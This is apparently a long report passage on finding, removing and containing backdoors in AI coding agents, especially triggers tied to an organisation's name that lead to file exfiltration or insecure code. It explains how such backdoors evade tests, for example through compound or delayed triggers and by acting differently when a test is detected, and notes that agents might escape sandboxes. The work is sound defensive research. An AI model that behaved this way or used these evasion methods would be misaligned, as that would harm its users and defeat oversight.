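The analysis can then use only the pairs in which one version produced the suspect behaviour and the other did not. If affiliation makes no difference, the behaviour is equally likely to appear in either version. The chance that it appears in the target's version in all k pairs is (1/2)^k, or about 3% for five pairs.

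A result that passes a 5% threshold is weak evidence if the testers compared many organisations. At that threshold, testing 100 organisations on a clean model could produce about five false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.05%. Eleven matched pairs would then have to differ in the same direction, or 15 if the testers compared 1,000 organisations. If the payload rate is 8% and the control never produces the payload, about 210 matched pairs would give a 95% chance of finding at least eleven that differ.

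Payloads that resemble ordinary mistakes require much larger tests. In CrowdStrike's results for one prompt, vulnerable code appeared in 19% of responses without the affiliation and 27.2% with it. Testers would need about 410 responses per version of the prompt for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 1,000 after correcting for 120 comparisons. By contrast, one confirmed case of an agent sending files to an unknown address should be enough to start an investigation.

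How much a clean result shows also depends on the number of tests. If 50 triggered tests produce no payload, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean 60 payloads a day at 1,000 requests a day. After 2,000 clean tests, the upper limit falls to about 0.15%, or one or two payloads a day. These limits apply only to the model version the company tested and the kinds of request it tried.

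### The cost of covering every organisation

An organisation's name may not activate a backdoor by itself, so testers also have to vary the task and circumstances. A company that runs 50 tests under each of 40 conditions needs 2,000 tests, plus controls. At an assumed ten cents each, the 2,000 tests cost $200. A developer that did the same for 10,000 organisations would need 20 million tests, costing $2 million. Long agent tasks could cost many times more, and the developer would have to repeat the work for each new model.

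Lamerton and Roger recommend shortening such a search by starting with the most plausible candidates and cutting down the list of conditions, for instance by grouping those with similar meanings. Backdoors tend to spread to related names, so a test of one bank might reveal an attack on another. But an attacker can reduce this spread by including counterexamples in the poisoned data, as Lamerton and Roger did.

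Dividing the work between developers and customers would be cheaper. Developers could test the model with the names of the most likely targets and give other customers a standard set of tasks in which to insert their own names. Each customer would pay for only a small part of the search and could keep its internal names private by running the tests on its own systems.

### What can defeat these tests

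Matched pairs work best when the trigger is an explicit name. If the trigger is a company's code or writing style, it remains after testers replace the name, so both versions of the task set off the payload and the comparison shows no difference. Testers can use another organisation's code as the control, but the two tasks will then differ in many other ways that could explain a difference in behaviour.

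Compound triggers, such as the earlier combination of a claimed federal employer and a policy question, reduce q, the share of tests that contain the trigger. If a backdoor required ten independent conditions, each present in half of the tests, only about one test in 1,000 would meet them all. With a payload rate of 8%, a tester would then need about 38,000 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting the backdoor, even with the right organisation's name in every test.

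In the 2028 scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the attackers could get past a developer's own tests by making the model act covertly only when it sees a second sign besides American software, such as a company name or government-related string that does not occur in the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box evaluation inadequate by itself for national security. A test in the target's own environment would be more likely to meet both conditions, but it could still miss a third, such as a particular type of task.

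A test can also end before the payload appears. A backdoor might activate only on a certain date, as in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment with the year in the system prompt, or only at the fiftieth step of a long task. Testers can change the date given to the model and run longer sessions, but each possible delay adds another condition to test. If the agent keeps memory between sessions, the trigger might appear in one session and the payload in another, so tests that reset the memory each time would not reveal the connection.

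A model may behave differently when it notices signs of a test. The activating conditions that Lamerton and Roger gave Petri included evidence that the situation was real rather than a researcher's experiment. Invented secrets, empty mailboxes and unusually tidy projects could all reveal a test. A company can build more convincing tests by copying real sessions from its own logs, but the copy must still respond realistically when the agent does something that the agent in the original session did not. The more realistic the environment, the more care testers must take to keep a triggered agent from reaching real systems or data.

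## Looking for a backdoor inside the model and removing it

Behavioural tests reveal a backdoor only when a test contains the trigger. White-box inspection also examines the model's weights and its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. An inspector can measure how strongly one word affects the processing of another, change an activation to see the effect, or compare a suspect model with a clean one. This may reveal traces of a backdoor even if no test triggers it. But it requires access to the weights, which most customers of commercial AI services lack.

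### A scanner that starts from the model's memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026. It relies on two observations about backdoored models: they often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the trigger disturbs how they process the rest of the input. The scanner works in four steps:

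1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often write out whole training examples, trigger included.
2. It groups the outputs that share short runs of characters, and joins the most common runs in the largest group into longer strings. It then cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.
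3. It scores each candidate by its effect on the model and keeps the ten best.
4. It places these ten before ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change.

For a candidate x, the score in the third step is

S(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD].

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, which measures how strongly the candidate influences the processing of the prompt's tokens. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A trigger should score low on A, H and D, because the model processes it almost separately from the request, the output becomes more predictable, and the normal answer becomes unlikely.

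The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed hostile sentence in response to the trigger, and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It missed the others because either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it too low. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

The team tested only two backdoors, despite the number of models. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and payload, and the other six shared a second pair. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easier to extract. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 of them in a row.

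Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that their method needs no knowledge of the payload holds for the search for candidates, but the last step has to measure a particular change in behaviour. They measured how similar the answers became when the payload was a fixed sentence, and how often the code was vulnerable when the payload was vulnerable code. They also weighted the score differently in the two cases. Someone worried about exfiltration would need another measure, such as whether the model connects to unfamiliar addresses, and a test environment that allows such connections.

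The team did not test triggers defined by meaning, and acknowledges that attackers can make triggers depend on context. Microsoft says payloads are harder to reconstruct when their outputs vary, and recommends using the scanner as part of a broader defence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea behind the scanner on its own backdoor, which responds to meaning, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

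A company's name in a file path is a fixed string, so the scanner might recover it. But the scanner's first step imitates the start of a chat, which may not make the model reproduce poisoned text that appeared as ordinary prose in the pretraining data. Even if the model did output the name, putting it before a question about the capital of France would probably not trigger a backdoor that also needs a file path and a request to install something.

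A clean scan therefore gives only weak reassurance. Suppose 1% of the models in a repository have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of one half of them and none of the rest. Even with no false alarms, a clean scan would lower the chance that a given model has a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.56%.

### Probes for coming misbehaviour

An earlier method reads the activations directly. In 2024, Anthropic built linear probes for the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had trained. The simplest probe used two short texts, in which an assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI and answered yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction d in the space of possible activations. The probe's score for a new prompt x is then

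s(x) = a(x) · d,

where a(x) is the model's activation at the prompt's last token. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave, before it has written anything.

Neither text contained the trigger or the payload, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model trained to write insecure code. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents. They did not separate triggered prompts from harmless ones in a model without the backdoor.

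The task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although picking it out required knowing the right answers. In some layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the largest source of variation in the activations. Anthropic suggested that its way of inserting the backdoor might have caused this, and left open whether probes would work on a model that had become deceptive naturally.

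Later work supports that objection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated text, and that these changes reveal the subject. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models' accuracy on a test of truthfulness ranged from 7.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher than that of models fine-tuned on clean data. It was easy to tell that something was odd about the models but hard to recover the trigger. A backdoor planted through a few hundred web pages and followed by months of other training might leave much fainter traces.

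### Steering along a probe direction

If a probe's direction controlled the backdoor as well as revealing it, a defender could use that direction to switch the backdoor off. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They built a direction from six questions in Anthropic's post and added it to the models' activations while the models ran, a technique called activation steering.

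This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have less need for such a direction.

The result is consistent with Anthropic's, because a direction can reveal a behaviour without controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this in models with one and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch, and a few could cause it without the trigger.

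Steering also calls for caution more generally, because a single vector can produce different behaviours at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one that produced four behaviours at four strengths. A direction that seems to represent "about to misbehave" in one test may therefore do something else when a defender steers the model along it.

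### Why recognising an organisation proves nothing

An internal feature for a meaningless string is suspicious in itself, because ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn one. But training on the web also produces features for thousands of companies and agencies, which the model needs in order to answer questions about them and work on their files. An inspector who finds a feature for a particular ministry therefore learns only that the ministry appeared in the training data.

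The inspector needs to show that the representation changes what the model does. One way is to run the same task under two organisations' names and copy the activations that represent the organisation from one run into the other. If this makes the agent contact an outside server, the representation is part of the cause. As a further check, the inspector can suppress the representation, which should stop the unwanted action.

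A change in behaviour can still be legitimate. An agent may rightly handle records more cautiously for a hospital than for a games studio, so the inspector also has to judge whether the change serves the user.

Anthropic's probes offer some hope of finding such a signal. The sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave one year and secure code when it gave another, but it answered other questions normally in both years. The probe separated the two years on coding questions but barely did so on the others, so it seems to have responded to the coming misbehaviour and not just to the date. For a backdoor aimed at a bank, a similar probe's score would stay low during most of the bank's work and rise when the agent was about to leak a file, but none of these experiments tested that.

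An inspector can also start from the action they fear and search for what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods learn a change to the model's activations that produces the known action, then compare that change with features that researchers can interpret. The methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

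Hughes and colleagues also assumed that the defender knew the payload. They first searched for inputs that made the models stop refusing harmful requests, but found only generic ways around the safety training and never the planted trigger. When they also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal, they recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Refusal is a well-studied behaviour with known internal directions, so the method may not transfer easily to a backdoor that makes an agent send files to the wrong address.

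### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

If a backdoor was added during fine-tuning, an inspector can compare the model from before and after. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for newly trained behaviour in the difference between the two sets of weights, without needing the training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons and found that this helped an auditor identify hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

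False alarms can be a problem, as they were for the weight-based method that Boisvert and colleagues tested. Poison in the pretraining data is a larger problem, because the earlier version then has the backdoor too and comparing the two versions may reveal nothing.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tries to avoid this by using another public model, possibly from a different developer, as the reference. The researchers fine-tune the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few or none of those prompts should contain the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the prompts where the activations still differ most.

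One of their test models is the earlier example with a compound trigger, in which the user claims to work for a federal employer and asks a policy question. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed on them. The top ten scored 0.32 for relevance to this backdoor, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.02. An auditor using this method would therefore have had useful clues.

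It was less good at identifying the exact condition. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the corresponding figures were 204 and 3.7. The researchers had added some prompts related to the triggers to the evaluation set, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A large collection may not contain a company's private project names, but the company could add those itself.

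### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed two kinds of undetectable backdoor for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which includes some of the cryptographic proofs mentioned earlier.

The first construction defeats an inspector who can only query the model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, and the model gives the attacker's chosen output whenever the signature is valid. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures without the secret key, an assumption that secure software updates also rely on. Under that assumption, an inspector cannot efficiently find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. The construction works on any model, but it does not guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

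The second hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple learning methods that start with random features. In the main version, the attacker draws the features from a distribution that looks properly random but contains a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The result does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

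Poisoned text alone cannot produce either construction. In the first, the attacker has to build the signature check into the model. In the second, the attacker can use exactly the data and training algorithm the customer specified, but must control the random numbers used in training. A customer who repeated that training with its own random numbers would get a clean model.

The constructions also fit poorly with affiliation triggers, because they use a trigger that only the attacker can supply, like a password. If a company's name is enough to set off a recognisable payload, anyone can expose the backdoor by trying the name. An attacker could instead use private details from the target's systems that outsiders could not guess, but the target could still run the model on those systems and see what it did. Current failures to find poisoned backdoors therefore reflect the limits of today's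 methods, and these proofs do not rule out better ones.

### Methods of removal

The simplest response to a suspected backdoor is to stop using the model. Removing the backdoor matters when no good alternative model exists, or when the developer would otherwise have to repeat an expensive training run. Ordinary post-training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, can also backfire. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that it made the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents harder to detect.

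A more selective approach retrains only the parts of the model that seem to hold the backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) shows that several triggers can coexist in one model without interfering. It then compares weights layer by layer to choose which components to retrain, and reports that this removes the triggered behaviour while changing few weights. The comparison needs a suitable reference model, so the method fits poisoned fine-tuning better than poisoned pretraining.

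*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) removes neurons to disable backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It finds that the trigger makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. Pruning could be harder when the trigger is an affiliation, such as a company's name, because the neurons that respond to the name may also hold legitimate knowledge about the company. It would be better to remove whatever connects the name to the covert behaviour, if an inspector could find it.

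Other methods try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then uses the internal mechanisms the two share to remove the unknown one. The method depends on how much the two backdoors share, and a dummy that switches off refusals might have little in common with a backdoor that makes an agent install a program for one company.

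Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the change, so the defender does not have to find an input that contains the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which a targeted version improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. In the targeted version, the defender chooses which behaviour to provoke and therefore still needs a reasonable guess about the payload.

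Most of this work uses fixed words or strings as triggers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to the attacks described here. Its agents' system prompt records the user's name, location and network address, and the triggers include particular cities, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. A range of addresses can identify an organisation much as a file path does. When a trigger is present, the agent first announces that it has recognised the trigger, then carries out the harmful task. This design could help researchers see whether a treatment removes the recognition, the harmful action or both.

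### Knowing whether removal worked

A defender who knows the trigger can test a treatment by trying the trigger many times before and after it. The test should also cover variations of the trigger, because a treatment that blocks only the original phrase might leave others working. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their smallest model, single tokens from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that quite different words could also work. For an affiliation trigger, the variations should include signs of the company other than its name.

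A model that passes a test after backdoor removal may still have the behaviour hidden inside it. Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to conceal it instead. One way to check is to retrain the model on poisoned examples and see how quickly the behaviour returns. Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor originally needed at least 750 poisoned examples. If it came back after 50, much of the original learning had probably survived. Slow relearning would be encouraging but would not prove that nothing remained.

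The defender also has to check that the treatment has not damaged the model. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm that steering does to written answers. The defender should therefore have a coding agent repeat complete tasks, including tasks for the targeted organisation, since the treatment may have erased useful knowledge of its systems.

None of these tests can directly confirm that a backdoor is gone if its trigger and payload are both unknown. A developer could estimate how well a removal method works by planting harmless backdoors of a similar kind, such as a marker that appears only in files from an invented company, and counting how many survive. If the method removed all of 20 planted backdoors, its true failure rate on backdoors of that kind could still be as high as about 14%. The developer would also have to plant the test backdoors at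 the same stage of training as the suspected attack, because a backdoor added by a brief fine-tuning run may be much easier to remove than one learned in pretraining.

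## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

The defences covered so far try to find the poison or the backdoor before it does harm. A company can also assume that its agent may have a backdoor and restrict what the agent can do. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. The agent in their study could do harm only by running a particular command, whatever trigger the attacker had chosen, and software can block a command regardless of why the model produced it.

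Suppose an employee at an engineering firm asks the firm's coding agent to fix a failing test. The project's files contain the firm's name, which sets off a backdoor. The agent looks for a confidential design document and tries to send it to an outside address. Whether it succeeds depends on the access and connections the firm has allowed it.

### Permissions and isolation

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. The agent can therefore open the design document if the employee can. Under the principle of least privilege, the firm would give the agent only the access its task requires, in this case the code and its tests. The agent could not then read the design document, so the attempt would fail at the first step.

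Least privilege also keeps the agent from deleting or changing files outside its task, but it can't protect the code the agent is working on, which may be the most valuable thing the firm owns. Passwords and access keys need particular care, because an attacker who obtains one can use it later from outside, where the limits on the agent don't apply. Credentials that expire when the task ends reduce this risk.

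To limit an agent's access, someone has to work out what each task needs, and an agent that lacks a necessary file will stop or do worse work. Firms may therefore grant broad access and leave it in place. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with US, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can alter contracts and approve payments. The guidance recommends checking authorisation at every request.

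The firm can also run the agent in a sandbox, a separate environment that contains only what the task needs. This would limit the damage from the payload in Hu and colleagues' experiments, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The attacker can change that program at any time after the model's release, so nobody can predict what it will do, but it should be able to reach only what is in the sandbox.

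A sandbox with an open internet connection does not stop the agent from sending out the files inside it, and the code the agent hands back may still be harmful. Setting up a sandbox also takes work, because the agent may need realistic copies of databases and other services to test its changes. The sandbox itself can also fail. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in August 2026 that agents might find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The warning was part of interim advice issued after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned or unintended actions.

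### Outgoing connections

To exfiltrate data, an agent needs both access to the data and a way to send it out, so limiting outgoing connections is the most direct protection. The NCSC recommends blocking all connections by default where possible and allowing only those on an approved list. The engineering firm's agent might need to reach the firm's code repository and one source of software packages. The attacker's address would not be on the list, so the transfer would fail even if the agent had already read the design document.

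The same rule would stop the agent from downloading an attacker's program from an unlisted server. It would not stop the agent from deleting files or leaking them through an approved service, such as company email. The NCSC also suggests proxies that control what the agent can do within a service, such as letting it download packages but not upload anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's tools may work outside the system that monitors the agent, so the firm has to restrict the tools' connections too.

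These limits make an agent less useful, because it can't look up documentation on unlisted websites or install a new package. Somebody also has to keep the list current. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC considers the most robust approach for particularly high-risk work to be a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand. A firm that works this way has to run the model inside the same environment, which rules out models available only as an online service.

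A refused connection can also reveal the backdoor. Many refusals will have innocent causes, such as a documentation page missing from the list. But if an agent tries to send a design document to an unknown server while fixing a test, the firm has good reason to stop using it and investigate.

### Approval, screening and logs

Some risky actions are too useful to ban, so the firm can require an employee to approve each one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give outgoing network traffic, system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the example, the employee would probably refuse a request to send a design document to an unfamiliar address, because doing so has nothing to do with fixing a failing test. A request to run an unfamiliar installation program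 during a setup task would be easier to approve by mistake.

Approval takes a lot of work if the firm applies it widely. If the firm's agents run 10,000 commands a day and each approval takes ten seconds, approving all of them would take about 28 hours of staff time a day. Approving only the riskiest 1% would take about 17 minutes, but employees who have approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

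Automated screening is faster. A fixed rule can block a known kind of command, such as one that downloads a program and immediately runs it, but it will also block some legitimate installers. A second language model can use context but makes mistakes. The general-purpose judges that Boisvert and colleagues tested missed most leaks in customer-service tasks.

Even an accurate screener may not be enough against a strong backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest model produced the payload in about half of its attempts, so a screener that caught 99% of payloads would still let one through roughly once every 200 triggered requests. A correctly enforced network rule would block all of these payloads if the attacker's server is not on the approved list.

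Logs can show what the agent read, where it tried to send that information and what was in its context at the time, though they do not prevent an attack. Investigators need that context to reproduce the trigger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, preventing agents from writing to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

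Agents produce long, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find. An agent that misuses its authorised access may also leave entries that look normal. Someone has to read the alerts and be able to act on them. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

### Hiding the organisation's name

The firm could also try to keep the trigger from reaching the model. Some signs of affiliation are easy to remove. The firm can leave its name out of the system prompt, give the agent a neutral account instead of an employee's email address, and give the project directory a neutral name. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, so neutral paths might have kept that backdoor inactive. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the name would also have activated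 it elsewhere in the session.

Names inside code and documents are harder to remove. Suppose a project mentions the firm and its products 300 times, and software removes each mention with a probability of 99%. On average three mentions will remain, and the chance that at least one remains is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). Partial removal may still help, because a backdoor that needs several signs would activate less often. But the firm doesn't know which signs the attacker used, so it can't tell whether it has removed enough. The layout of the code, the subject matter and the writing style would also remain.

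Removing names also makes the agent less useful, since it needs real file and module names to do its work. The firm could use software to replace each name with its own consistent stand-in and restore the real names in the agent's output, but the software would have to do this correctly in every file and command.

Hiding the firm's name would also keep the agent from using what it legitimately knows about the firm, such as how its published software works. The agent could hardly draft a letter to a customer without knowing who was sending it. Hiding the name therefore suits self-contained tasks best, such as writing a general sorting function. For other work, it can lower the risk but can't replace limits on the agent's actions or matched-pair tests that use the real name.

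### Advice and code that pass these limits

A coding agent is meant to change code, so it can weaken that code without any unusual permission or connection. It needs even less access to give slanted advice, which is only text. Hu and colleagues did not test a payload that adds vulnerabilities suited to each project, and it is an open question whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such a payload as durably as a fixed command.

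Code review checks the code an agent writes rather than the actions it takes. Automated scanners can find known mistakes, such as obsolete security settings, but subtler flaws are harder to find. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the compromised agent introduces subtle flaws such as timing errors and gaps in login checks. A reviewer who finds one of these flaws can fix it but has no reason to suspect an attack.

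Review would reduce the harm from such an agent but might not remove the target's disadvantage. For example, if reviewers caught half of the vulnerable programs in CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, the share of programs with vulnerabilities would fall from 27.2% to 13.6% for prompts that mentioned Tibet and from 19% to 9.5% for prompts without added details. The relative gap would stay the same, and it would widen if the target's flaws were harder to spot.

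A model from another developer could do some of the reviewing, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers for this reason. This may help less if the poison was on the public web, because both developers may have trained on it. The reviewing model would also see the target's name in the code, so the same trigger could affect it.

Firms should also keep a record of which model version wrote each code change. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, nobody discovers the compromise for nine months. Companies then have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe. A record would show which code to examine first, though it would not identify the flaws.

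No tool checks advice for slant the way a code scanner checks code for flaws. People can check important claims against original sources or ask an independent expert, but this uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save. Hershkovitz recommends that government agencies assume some poisoning will occur and plan how to work under that uncertainty. He also proposes exercises to test how analysts and decision-makers behave when a model's output is plausible but unreliable.

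### What developers, deployers and evaluators can each do

A company that deploys an agent can set its permissions, but it relies on the developer to protect the training data because it usually can't inspect that data itself. The developer, in turn, can't see most customers' networks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, outside services, tool providers and users.

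Developers have to protect the model as well as its training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each release, and that developers regularly check the deployed model against a cryptographic hash of the approved version. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has weakened the data filters. Separate teams could work on different filters so that no insider understands the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that such measures slow development, and that dividing the work between teams could produce worse filters.

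Forethought's January 2026 research note compares three levels of protection. At the lowest level, a company only audits its finished models. At the second, it also prevents anyone from secretly replacing a deployed model. At the highest, it also tracks all training data. Forethought suspected that leading companies were then at the lowest level. Its later research agenda calls for strict access controls on the training process, even for executives, whom Forethought considers possible attackers.

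Outside evaluators can test claims that a developer or government has reasons not to examine closely. Brundage (2026) wrote in January that AI systems received less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* argues that the US executive branch has good reason to check the models the government uses for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the branch's own leaders. It also says that every institution positioned to evaluate these models belongs to the executive branch and keeps its evaluations classified. An evaluator outside the executive branch would need enough access to run realistic tests, including some under the agencies' own names.

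### Official guidance on training data and agents

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. The government intended the code to contribute to an international standard.

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the NCSC and other agencies, gives more detailed advice on training data. It recommends hashes, digital signatures and a tamper-resistant record of every change to a dataset. It also advises companies that use someone else's model to ask for certification that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate can't cover poison that nobody has found, and the guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

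Later research casts doubt on some of this advice. The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest this would do little against a simple backdoor. The NSA and its partners also suggest trusting web content only when it appears on many sites. This would stop an attacker who controls a few pages, but a campaign of the kind Graf and colleagues studied would place similar comments on thousands of pages.

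The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the coding agent in the example above, since it works on confidential code. In its August 2026 advice, the NCSC sets out controls for higher-risk uses and tells organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model. The NCSC said formal guidance would eventually replace this advice.

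### Proposals on the integrity of AI systems

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce adequate defences, and propose four measures for the US government:

- **Attack exercises.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private specialists tried to poison models on separate test systems. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and could become mandatory for large federal contractors by its third year.
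- **Voluntary standards.** NIST would set three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against groups of about ten people with up to $1 million, and the highest against states able to commit 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion over several years.
- **Information sharing.** A new centre would let AI companies, data-centre operators and security agencies exchange warnings, with legal protection for companies that share details of poisoning attacks.
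- **Research.** Government research agencies would hire three programme managers to work on detecting compromised models, securing AI infrastructure and limiting what untrusted models can do.

The attack exercises would be most informative about insiders and hackers. Poisoning pretraining data is the route open to the most attackers, but it is also the hardest to rehearse. Banerjee and Aarne say they are unsure how to test it, because later training may remove the behaviour and a realistic test would have to include the whole training process.

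The information-sharing centre could be especially useful against a backdoor aimed at one organisation, since the target may be the only one to see it act. But the proposed members do not include ordinary customers. A firm that noticed its agent trying to contact an unknown server would have to report the attempt to the developer or a security agency, and rely on them to warn the model's other users.
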